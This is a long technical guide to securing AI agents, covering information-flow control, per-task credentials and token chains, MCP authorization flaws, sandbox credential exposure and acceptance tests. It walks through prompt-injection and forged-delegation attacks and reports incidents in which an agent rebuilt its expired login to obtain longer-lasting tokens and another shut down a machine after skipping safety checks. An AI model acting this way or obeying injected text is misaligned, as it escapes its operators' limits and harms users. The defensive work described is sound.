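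A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% with prompts alone to 0.2% with the boundary. Agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the boundary (60.9%, down from 79.1%), but without it they had often exposed protected data while fulfilling a request. Counting only useful work that exposed no protected data, completion rose by about 22 percentage points with the boundary in a weighted analysis.

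The boundary did not stop every inference. In four trials, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that had never entered its context. In another, the agent drew conclusions from the number of records left after filtering. Similarly, if a personnel database hides salaries but counts matching employees, an agent could ask how many people named Jane Smith earn more than $50,000, then $75,000, and so on. Together, the answers would narrow down her salary, even though each question looks harmless on its own.

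### Following the data into the call

A call to an approved tool with approved permissions can still contain the wrong data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to Bob, whose address is in a shared set of notes. An attacker edits the notes and replaces Bob's address with their own. The assistant then makes the kind of call the user wanted, but the minutes go to the attacker. A list of approved recipients would stop this, but an assistant that writes to new people every day can't rely on one.

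Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data leaves the system. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines such labels with two separate models. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools or change the program, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains.

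To email Bob the minutes, the program would read the notes, use the quarantined model to find his address, save it in a variable and send the email. An instruction in the notes to forward the whole mailbox would have no effect, because the program has no step that does this. An attacker could still change the saved address, so separating the models is not enough.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how, before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and these records to a policy function that allows or denies the call. In this example, the records show that the address came from notes that outsiders can edit and that only the team may read the minutes. A policy that requires every recipient to be a permitted reader would refuse the attacker's address. *Open Challenges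 in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the same point with an altered recipient.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks labels while the agent works. Once the planning model has read untrusted text, that text may influence everything the model writes afterwards. If a label-tracking system marks all of that output as untrusted, the agent soon can't do anything important. FIDES therefore hides selected information from the planning model.

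AgentCap's check on payment recipients is similar to these designs but simpler, because it only looks for the value in a trusted source and doesn't track data through a whole program. All three depend on correct labels. If someone marks the shared notes as trusted, or lists an outsider as a permitted reader of the minutes, the system will apply its rules using the wrong label.

Reports on how much CaMeL reduces task completion are encouraging but vague. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that it stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the reduction comparatively modest. AgentCap's losses of 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points on ordinary tasks give a rough idea of the effect of a related check, though a different design could lose more or less.

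How much these checks limit an agent depends heavily on the kind of task. The FIDES evaluation separates tasks in which the data determines what the agent does next from those in which it doesn't. "Send the minutes to Bob" takes the same steps whatever the minutes contain, but for "Deal with the requests in my inbox", the agent has to read the messages to know which tools it needs. An agent that must fix its plan before reading them can't complete such a task without asking the user or planning again with untrusted text in its context.

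The shop's support agent doesn't need most of these mechanisms. Ordinary code already supplies the order number, price and delivery status. The model reads the ticket only to choose between a refund, a replacement and a referral to an employee, so none of the ticket's text goes into a tool call's arguments. An attacker can still influence that choice, so the code has to confirm that the parcel is lost before it issues a refund. A personal assistant has to use names, dates and addresses from other people's messages in its tool calls, so it benefits most from tracking where each value came from.

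## Issuing credentials and passing authority to other agents

After the shop's check approves an $80 refund, the runtime has to present a credential to the payment service. That service has no access to the ticket. It carries out any request the credential allows and logs the name on the credential. The shop has to decide whose credential the agent uses, how much it permits, and how much of that access another agent receives when it takes over part of the work.

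### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent credentials is to lend it a person's login. If the shop's support manager signs in once and the agent works in that session, every system the agent contacts records the manager's name. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because it followed an instruction on a web page. The logs show an employee using access they really have, and no field records that a program was acting unattended.

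With a standing service key, the logs at least identify the agent's service, though not the ticket it was working on. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock explains that such keys were meant for long-lived software such as payroll systems. An agent may finish its work in minutes, but the key remains in memory, logs or environment variables, where someone can copy it.

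The agent can also have its own identity and receive a separate grant of access for each task. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, gives each agent an identity, with separate documented procedures for agents acting alone and agents acting for a user.

| Arrangement | Audit | Revocation | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's full login | names the person but not the agent | ends the person's session too | everything that person can reach |
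| Standing service key | names the service but not the task | stops every task that uses the key | everything the service can reach, until someone changes the key |
| Own identity, one grant per task | can name the agent, the task and the person behind it | stops one task | what the task needs, until the grant expires |

Issuing credentials per task is safer in every column but takes more work. Somebody has to operate the service that issues the grants, and agents can't start new tasks when it is down. For a hobby project that reads one public database, a narrow standing key is probably good enough. Silverlock suggests that companies start with a single agent that can access an important system.

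The audit benefit also depends on the services recording the extra names. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

### What a good grant contains

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. If an attacker copies one from a log file, the service can't tell the attacker from the agent, so a good grant limits how useful a copied token is.

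The grant should name the task and the resource. If it leaks, a grant to "refund order 7731 for ticket 5512" can do much less damage than a grant to "issue refunds". It should also expire when the task ends, which for an agent is often within minutes. The operator needs a way to revoke it sooner, and a short lifetime limits the damage if a service is slow to process the revocation.

Audience restriction limits a token to one named service. Without this restriction, a compromised order service could take the token an agent sends it and use that token at the payment service.

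Binding the token to one holder, also called sender-constraining, protects against theft. The holder keeps a private key and proves possession of it with each request, so a thief needs the key as well as the token. The runtime should hold this key where the model can't access it. Silverlock points out that the proof in DPoP, one standard for sender-constraining, covers a request's method and address but not its body or query parameters. The proof can show that the right program asked for a refund, but not that the amount is right, so the shop still needs its check on arguments.

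### A token chain for one refund

OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from January 2020, lets a program trade one token for another with a different purpose. The new token can name both the person whose authority it carries (`sub`) and the program now acting (`act`). Programs that acted earlier can appear nested inside `act`.

Exchanging a token doesn't automatically reduce access, because the token service's policy determines what it issues. For attenuation, that policy must ensure that each new token permits only actions the previous token permitted, has a refund limit no higher than the previous one, and expires no later.

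Suppose a customer opens ticket 5512 at 10:00. The support manager has already approved a template for lost parcels, and ordinary code fills in the order number and price. The support agent uses a sub-agent to look up the order.

| Token | Holder | Accepted only by | Permits | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, issued for the ticket | support agent's runtime | token service | reading order 7731 and refunding up to $80 | 10:15 |
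| B, exchanged from A | sub-agent's runtime | order service | reading order 7731 | 10:03 |
| C, exchanged from A | support agent's runtime | payment service | one refund of up to $80 on order 7731 | 10:06 |

All three tokens name the manager as `sub`. In token B, `act` names the sub-agent, with the support agent nested inside.

If an injection hijacks the sub-agent, the sub-agent may try to issue a refund with token B. The payment service rejects B because B is for the order service. The token service won't exchange B for a refund token for the same reason, and because B doesn't include permission to issue refunds. If the sub-agent sends B to an attacker's server, the attacker can't use it without the sub-agent's key. The sub-agent can still read one order for three minutes.

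A hijacked support agent can do more, because it holds token A. It could exchange A for a refund token twice and pay out $160, even though each refund token is limited to $80. To prevent this, the token service has to record that it has already issued a refund token for the ticket, or the payment service has to detect the repeated refund.

Capability tokens such as macaroons and Biscuit offer another way to narrow access. Any holder can add a restriction to the token that no later holder can remove. An agent can therefore pass on a narrower token without contacting a token service, but the shop has no central record of the handover unless the agents report it.

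Recording a chain is also easier than enforcing it. Darinor describes the nested list of actors as a delegation chain that nobody enforces yet.

### How much the narrowing achieved in a simulation

Dantuluri and Sundi audited three popular frameworks and found that none narrowed authority when one agent handed work to another. To add this, they built a small broker that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, the broker issues a narrower token and binds it to the receiving agent's workload identity, a cryptographic credential that shows which program is running. It then checks every tool call against the token.

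One simulation had 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource, and 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent. With a shared bearer token, the sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could take an average of 1.5, exactly the actions it had been assigned.

The size of that reduction means little, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the environment and generated the tasks. Any broker that worked correctly would have confined the sub-agent to its task. The researchers put more weight on the fact that the sub-agent's reach doesn't grow when a company adds tools. That should hold outside the simulation if somebody sets the scope of each task correctly. The simulation supplied those scopes, so it doesn't show how well a company could work them out.

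The broker also rejected 11 attacks on its design and 200,000 forged tokens. The forgeries are weak evidence, since any sound signature scheme should reject random or altered tokens. In another test, an attacker who could present the sub-agent's workload identity used the sub-agent's stolen token successfully. Binding a token to a holder therefore protects it only as well as the company protects the holder's identity. An attacker who obtained the broker's signing secret could presumably issue tokens for anything.

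Such a broker adds little delay. In tests on a laptop, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4. But the tests used no live model or real framework, the researchers have not released the code, and their employer sells a related product.

### What MCP's rules provide and leave out

MCP has its own rules for tokens, and they affect many agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits.

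The Model Context Protocol's current rules, in *Authorization* (2026), require a client to name the server it wants a token for. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and may not accept or pass along any other token.

The rules are much looser elsewhere. Authorization is optional, and the rules cover only servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment, where other code with the same access may be able to read them. The tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it at the server it was issued for until it expires.

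Scopes can also accumulate. If an operation needs a scope the client lacks, the client requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. This saves the user from approving the same access repeatedly, but an agent that needed write access for one step may keep it for the rest of the session. CreepScope showed in tests how much unnecessary access builds up this way.

Dantuluri and Sundi note that MCP has no rule for narrowing access when one agent delegates to another, and no record of the delegation chain. MCP also has no policy for individual tools or their arguments, and Silverlock says the runtime or the tool server must enforce one. A company can therefore follow the MCP rules and still give its support agent a token that lets it refund any order.

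Many servers don't implement these rules. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers. They used search engines for internet-connected machines to find candidates, then contacted each one to confirm it.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
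| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the servers without authentication that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, which makes their number less alarming. However, one was a customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The search could miss servers on private networks, so the percentages describe only publicly visible servers.

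Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaw, present in 114 servers, let anyone register a client program with any return address. An attacker could register a program with their own website as the return address and send a victim the login link. If the victim logged in and agreed, the server would send the login code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token. On 81 of the servers, the attacker could also avoid PKCE, a safeguard that ties a login code to the program that requested it.

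An attacker who gets a token this way doesn't need to steal it, because the server mistakenly issues it to them. A narrow scope would still limit the damage, but a short lifetime might not help much, because the attacker may also get a way to renew the token.

Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that allowed open registration, which is where the most common flaw occurs, so their 119 servers are not a fair sample of all servers that use OAuth. Their paper is from May 2026, before the July revision discouraged open registration and kept it for compatibility with older systems. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since.

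### When the agent's own machine holds the credential

A well-scoped token may still be exposed if the runtime puts it where the agent's code can read it. Amazon's AgentCore strongly isolates each agent in its own small virtual machine, but it delivers temporary credentials for a cloud role to that machine through a metadata service, like the one that makes server-side request forgery so dangerous.

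BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows that any code inside the machine can read those credentials. In two of AgentCore's components, an AWS user with a particular permission can run commands as administrator on the same machine as the agent. Amazon's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission. The commands don't pass through the model, so its training and guardrails can't block them.

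The attacker in this case must already have some access to the company's AWS account. The attack gives them the agent's permissions without breaching the virtual machine's boundary. The credentials were short-lived, which is usually good practice, but code inside the machine can read the new ones after each change. The role alone determines what the attacker can do with the stolen credentials.

BeyondTrust therefore recommends giving AgentCore's code interpreter and browser no role unless they need one. The other two components require a role, so the operator has to limit what that role can access. Default roles can be too broad. According to SecureWorld's *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor*, BeyondTrust found that Amazon's starter toolkit came with a role that could read everything in the company's S3 file storage.

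Detecting an attack also requires configuration, because by default Amazon's audit log records the creation of these components but not the calls an attacker would use to extract the credentials.

A later flaw gave attackers another way to run code in the sandbox. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that a crafted package name could make AgentCore's installation function run commands inside the code interpreter. If the customer had attached a role, those commands could read its credentials. Amazon's first fix was incomplete, and the second came in July 2026. AWS (2026), in *CVE-2026-16796*, advises customers who can't update to keep untrusted or model-generated text out of that function, which rules out package names that an agent takes from a stranger's README.

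### Adding the secret outside the sandbox

Claude Code's web version uses a proxy to keep the user's GitHub credential out of the sandbox. Microsoft applies this idea more widely in Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems. Microsoft's August 2026 article *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* explains why the company's engineers changed the design.

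During an early test with no attacker involved, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired as intended. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to its file system, including a longer-lasting one for renewing access.

Microsoft's current design works in four steps:

1. A program in the sandbox, such as the version-control tool `git`, asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a piece of text that is useless anywhere else.
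2. The program puts the handle in its request, which has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation match, and that nothing has used the handle before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.

The real credential never enters the sandbox's files, the sandbox's memory or the model's prompt. Microsoft considers an allowlist of destinations insufficient by itself, because the list has to let the agent reach GitHub, which is where an attacker would use a stolen GitHub credential.

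A hijacked agent can still misuse a handle for any operation the handle covers. The proxy also can't protect secrets that arrive as ordinary data. In another of Microsoft's incidents, the agent found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them, but in August it was still an internal pilot.

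### Microsoft's product and Cloudflare's design

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model has similar aims, but Silverlock presents it as a reference architecture, so there is no record of how it performs in use. Microsoft had run its agent in production for a year by August 2026, but its article describes incidents and design choices and gives no measurements.

| | Azure SRE Agent | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|
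| Maximum access | depends on the role of the person asking | an approved task template, limited by the authority of whoever starts the task |
| Credential | stays outside the sandbox, and each handle works once | lasts for one task and needs a key held by the runtime |
| During the task | reads proceed, changes wait for approval, deletions are blocked | permissions can only shrink |
| Human approval | every change | new templates and selected high-risk actions |

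Cloudflare's most distinctive idea, the Trust Ratchet, removes permissions once a task touches protected data. Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. At first the agent is allowed to contact the processor, read two ledgers, open a support case and post a summary to the finance team. When the processor's report arrives, the runtime withholds it from the model and withdraws the agent's access to the processor and the support desk. The model receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.

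If a ledger entry then contains an instruction to attach the account history to a support case, the agent can't follow it, even though the original grant allowed support cases. The agent can still post the summary, which contains only a status and some totals. This addresses Willison's lethal trifecta more precisely than a fixed rule would, because the agent can communicate freely until it holds data it could leak.

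The ratchet will also block legitimate work. An agent that finds an error in the report can't ask the processor about it, and no one can restore the permission during the task. Someone has to authorize a new task in a fresh environment, and any protected data carried into that task keeps its restrictions. Silverlock accepts that coarse rules will cause many such refusals and suggests using the logs to improve the templates for later tasks.

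Microsoft's product is less rigid, but some of its settings are weaker than the August article describes. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent at the Reader level asks for temporary access when it needs to change something, while one at the Privileged level has standing permission to make changes. The article describes outbound traffic as denied by default, but Microsoft's network documentation listed "Unrestricted" as the default mode in June. Microsoft may have changed the default in between, so customers should check the setting.

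Microsoft also wants to relax the approval rule for changes. Its engineers are building a separate guard to judge each change by the operation, the target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes can proceed unattended. They describe this as the least settled part of the design. They are cautious partly because the agent once shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five safety checks. The agent was authorized to shut it down, and a better credential would not have stopped it.

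The two companies differ most over agents that serve several people. Microsoft uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memory and credentials are available, so that a junior employee can't use an administrator's access through the agent. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet solve the general problem end to end. In his example, only Alice is allowed to see revenue data. The agent summarises a discussion using a document only she can open, and then Bob asks about it. Role checks can keep Bob from opening the document, but the agent's context or a stored answer may already contain the figures.

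The shop's support agent avoids this problem if each ticket starts with an empty context and a grant for one order. An assistant in a team's shared chat can either keep a separate context for each person, which makes it less useful for group work, or use only the information that everyone in the chat may see.

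## Testing whether the limits hold

The shop has narrowed the support agent's tools, isolated its code, and limited its connections and credentials. Any of these controls may contain a mistake, as controls in several commercial products did. To find mistakes, a tester assumes that an attacker writes every word the model produces, then checks what the attacker can still do.

This test can use a script in place of a live model, as in the audits of LangChain and LangGraph. The script sends the runtime the tool calls an attacker would want the model to make, while the rest of the system stays as it is in normal use.

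A refusal rate measures how often the model declines harmful requests, not whether the runtime would block a harmful call. Harm occurs only if the model proposes such a call and the runtime executes it, and a test with a live model measures both steps together. Suppose one attack in a hundred gets the model to propose a harmful call, and the runtime checks nothing. A tester who tries 50 attacks has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no harm, and might conclude that the limits work. A script that sends harmful calls directly to the runtime would expose the missing check on its first call, and its result stays valid when the company changes models.

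The assumption is reasonable even though good models resist most attacks, because attackers can retry, and Claude complied almost every time in Anthropic's phishing test. Every useful agent can also do some harm, because an agent that can issue refunds can issue a wrong one. The tester should therefore list everything that gets through and compare it with what the owner has agreed to risk. For the shop's agent, the agreed risk might be one refund of up to $80 on the ticket's own order. Refusal rates help estimate how often these remaining harms will occur.

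### Twelve experiments on four frameworks

In November 2026, Lazer and colleagues tested LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw with twelve kinds of attack. Their attacker could supply text, files or memory entries, or pose as another agent, but had no stolen credentials and no prior access to the machine. They counted an attack as successful only if the forbidden effect occurred, not if the model merely proposed a harmful command.

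| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection in the user's request | one of four wordings made the model call an unneeded secret-reading tool in every framework except AutoGen; no answer revealed the secret |
| Prompt injection in a retrieved document | same as above |
| Chaining permitted tools to copy a secret | all four read the secret file |
| Injected shell commands | no damage; an approval step stopped LangChain, and the model made no attempt in the others |
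| Encoded instruction passed to a component with more access | three created the attacker's file; LangChain created one with the wrong name |
| File link changed after the check | all four read the forbidden file |
| File path leading out of the permitted folder | all four blocked it |
| Command passed from a planning agent to an executing agent | a filter blocked the remote shell in all four |
| False claims in the conversation history | the agents repeated them in 66.9% to 92.8% of answers |
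| False claims in long-term memory | the agents repeated them in 45.1% to 49.3% of answers |
| Forged delegation from one agent to another | all four disclosed the secret without a check, and none did with one |
| Forged approval from a reviewer | all four created the forbidden file without a check, and none did with one |

In the chained-tools experiment, the user asked for a summary of a deployment report. The agent also had tools for reading, encoding and writing files, and no rule limited their use to that task. All four frameworks let the agent read a secret it didn't need, but how many of the remaining steps the agent carried out varied by framework.

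In one of the two file experiments, all four systems blocked a path that led out of the permitted folder. In the other, the software checked a link to a harmless file, but the researchers redirected the link before the agent read it, so the agent read a private file instead. A company that tested only fixed paths would have wrongly concluded that its file boundary was sound.

Taking tools away from one component didn't help when its output went straight to another that had them. In the encoded-instruction experiment, the first component could only decode text, but the second treated the decoded text as an instruction and created the file. The forged delegation worked similarly until Lazer and colleagues added a check on whether the sender had the right to delegate. If the sender didn't, the software removed the requested action and file path, and withheld the file-reading tool from the receiving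 agent. To stop forged approvals, they required a structured record naming the action, the file and the request, and a coordinator verified it. Legitimate requests still went through.

Some of the good results depend on the model rather than the software. In the shell experiment, only LangChain's approval step was tested by an actual attempt. AutoGen's clean result on prompt injection likewise shows only that the model did not call the secret-reading tool. The filter against remote shells did receive a malicious command, but the shell was simulated, and the filter looked for known patterns, which an attacker may be able to avoid.

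All the experiments used gpt-4o-mini, an old model that attempted every unauthorized call in Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark. A current model would probably resist more of the injections, and perhaps more of the false memories, but the checks would still be missing.

The researchers added some of the protections themselves, so developers can't expect them from a default installation. Some of the weaknesses also came from the researchers' code. In the changed-link experiment, the LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen versions relied on path checks that the researchers had built into their test applications, so the result is better evidence of a common programming mistake than of a flaw in each framework.

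### An acceptance procedure

These attack classes, and the credential risks that the experiments did not cover, suggest six tests to run before an agent goes live. The tester runs them on a copy of the real system that has the same policy, proxy and token service but uses test accounts and invented customers. Forbidden files contain unique marker text that is easy to search for.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition | Evidence to keep |
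|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls, for every tool | sends wrong values, missing values and calls to tools outside the policy | no forbidden call takes effect | each call, the rule that refused it, and the test payment account's statement |
| Forbidden file | tries to read a marked file directly, by a path out of the folder, and through a link changed after the check | the marker reaches neither the agent's code nor the prompt | the operating system's file log, all tool results and the full prompt |
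| Forbidden destination | tries to reach the tester's own server from every tool and from the agent's code, including through redirects and name lookups | the server and its name server receive nothing | logs from both servers and the proxy |
| Expired token | uses a token one minute after it expires | the service refuses it, and the agent can't obtain another without a new grant | the token's identifier and expiry time, and the service's log |
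| Sub-agent asking for more | requests a broader token, then sends the main agent a forged approval | neither attempt increases what the sub-agent can do or cause | both requests, both refusals and the chain of tokens |
| Revocation drill | withdraws the agent's grant in the middle of a task | every service refuses the agent within a time limit set beforehand | the time of revocation, and the last success and first refusal at each service |

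Each test also needs a permitted action that should succeed. If the payment service is down, every refund fails, and the control appears to work even if it doesn't. The tester should also switch off the control once, inside the test environment, and confirm that the forbidden action then succeeds. Otherwise, the action could be failing because of a typo in the test script rather than because the control blocked it.

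The revocation drill is the most likely to surprise the shop. In the earlier refund example, the refund token was valid until 10:06. Suppose that at 10:01 an employee revokes the ticket token it came from. If the payment service checks only the refund token's signature and expiry time, it keeps accepting that token for another five minutes. The shop can shorten the token's lifetime or make the payment service check with the token service before every refund. Checking every time makes the revocation take effect immediately, but it adds delay, and refunds stop whenever the token service is down.

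The tester should also script the harmful sequences described earlier, such as two refunds on one ticket, or two simultaneous refunds just below the daily limit. Timing problems may not appear by chance, so the tester has to pause the software between the check and the action and make the change during the pause, as Lazer and colleagues did with the file link.

Evidence that the limits hold should come from outside the agent, since its answer can look harmless even after a leak. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, similarly argues that a correct answer doesn't show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. It also distinguishes what influenced an action from what supported it. For example, a false memory can cause an agent to issue a refund without being a valid reason for one, so a log that only lists events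 in order may not explain a failure.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call in terms that also work as a list of fields for each log entry:

- the people and agents whose authority the call relies on;
- the operation;
- its target;
- its arguments;
- the scope of the grant;
- the time and session;
- the source of the content that led to the call.

The shop should add the version of the policy in force to the log so that it can repeat the test later. It also has to protect the log, because an agent that can edit its own record can hide a failure. Wang and colleagues found few reports of records that reveal tampering, so a company shouldn't assume that its monitoring product provides them.

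The tests need repeating whenever a tool, rule or framework version changes. A fix needs new tests as well as the old ones. LangChain's first fix for its web crawler missed redirects, so a tester who repeated only the original attack would have approved it.

### How to read zero failures

Suppose a control lets through a fraction p of attacks, and each trial is an independent random draw. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

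p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an adversarial model. If these had been random draws, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% in the first case and 10% in the second, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. When no trial fails, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

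But the attacks in a test suite are the ones the tester thought of, not a random sample, and an attacker keeps looking for one the tester missed. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker rejected 200,000 forged tokens, which by this formula puts its failure rate below 0.0015%, but that figure does not cover the stolen token that worked.

Repetition adds little when the check is ordinary code, because the same call under the same conditions should get the same answer every time. It is better to cover every rule and every kind of value the rule distinguishes. For `issue_refund`, the shop could test these:

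- three kinds of order: the ticket's own, another customer's, and none;
- five kinds of amount: within the limit, one cent above it, negative, not a number, and missing;
- five delivery statuses, of which only "lost" justifies a refund;
- an operation key that is present or missing.

That makes 3 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 150 combinations, and exactly one should succeed. A test program can try them all in seconds. AgentCap applies the same idea to a policy by searching all 28 pairs of permissions.

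This works when the policy is small and the check is deterministic, and someone has to identify the right kinds of value to test. Tests using random dollar amounts, or a list of kinds that left out "not a number", would have missed ScopeGate's early flaw. Reading the code is a useful second check, because a reader may notice a comparison that the tests never run.

Sampling is still necessary when a model decides whether to allow a request, as in Anthropic's auto mode, because the model may answer the same request differently and nobody can list every possible wording. The tester should let attackers adapt to earlier refusals and report how many attempts they had. Even then, the result may not hold for other attackers.

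### Measuring what the limits cost

A runtime that refuses everything would pass every security test above unless someone also checked that permitted actions work. The shop therefore needs a second test with the live model, because how much the controls interfere with legitimate work depends on how the model reacts when a tool is missing or a call fails. The shop can use test accounts to replay a sample of old tickets with and without the controls, and compare four things.

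| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly refused actions | the share of legitimate tool calls that the controls refuse |
| Unfinished tasks | the share of tickets the agent can't complete, compared with the run without controls |
| Delay | the added time on a typical ticket and on the slowest ones, including time spent waiting for people |
| Requests to users | approvals per ticket, and per employee per day |

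The number of refused requests can differ widely from the number of unfinished tasks. An agent without `change_address` may leave every address change unfinished without ever having a request refused. Another agent may have several requests refused and still find a permitted way to complete the task.

The formula for zero failures is more useful here, because ordinary customers aren't searching for gaps and the shop can draw its tickets at random. If the shop randomly chooses 300 tickets that each call for a refund and the controls refuse none of them, the true rate of wrongful refusals is probably below 1% for similar tickets. ScopeGate refused none of its ten legitimate calls, but even if those calls had been a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%.

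Asking users for approval is also a security measure. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares frequent approval requests to attacks that flood people with login notifications until they accept one. If a control passes its tests only because an employee approves 300 actions a day, the tester should measure which unsafe actions that employee still catches late in the day.

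Lazer and colleagues' memory experiments show why a report should cover both resistance to attack and performance without an attack. OpenClaw repeated the fewest false claims from the conversation, but it was right in only 61.3% of the sessions without false claims, compared with 87.5% to 90.7% for the other three. It may have resisted the attack partly because it picked up less of what anyone told it. In the authorization experiments, the ordinary tasks succeeded, but the researchers don't report how often legitimate requests were refused.

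The shop should set its limits before it sees the results. It might accept no forbidden effects and no more than one wrongly refused refund in every hundred legitimate ones. If the controls refuse more legitimate refunds than that, an employee can loosen the rule responsible and run the forbidden calls again.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

OWASP, the software security organization, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first three risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and the abuse of identity and privilege (OWASP, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's underlying principle of "least agency" as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The suggested measures include least privilege, strict input validation and human oversight.

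The list is a catalogue of risks and, unsurprisingly, seems to lack a measurable threshold. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*, an unsigned reference page and a weak source, says the list has no audit procedures or criteria for evidence. The way researchers use the list also suggests that it lacks a threshold. Lazer and colleagues matched their twelve experiments to six of the ten entries and left out the one on identity and privilege abuse. A vendor's statement that it "tested against the OWASP Top 10" could therefore mean many things, so a customer should ask which attacks the vendor ran and what those attacks were able to do.

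NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, revoke an agent's keys, handle delegation, and keep logs that agents can't tamper with. The acceptance tests cover roughly the same subjects, but the paper poses them as open questions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

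The August post gives firmer advice, recommending separate identities for agents and short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work at only one service. A tester can turn each recommendation into a yes-or-no test, but the post doesn't specify how long a token should last or how quickly revocation should take effect. In September, NIST also finished general guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as covering how organizations issue, verify and revoke tokens.

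NIST also plans versions of its standard catalogue of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed in October 2026. The title follows an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so readers can find NIST's newer pages on AI agents by searching for "SI agents".

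A single acceptable failure rate for all agents would be of little use, because one error in a thousand is tolerable for refunds but not for deletions of customer databases. Standard pass conditions would be more useful, because every system should reject an expired token. NIST's planned practice guide, with example systems built in its laboratories, would be a good place for them. In November, the project was still collecting comments and had not published a draft description, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it.
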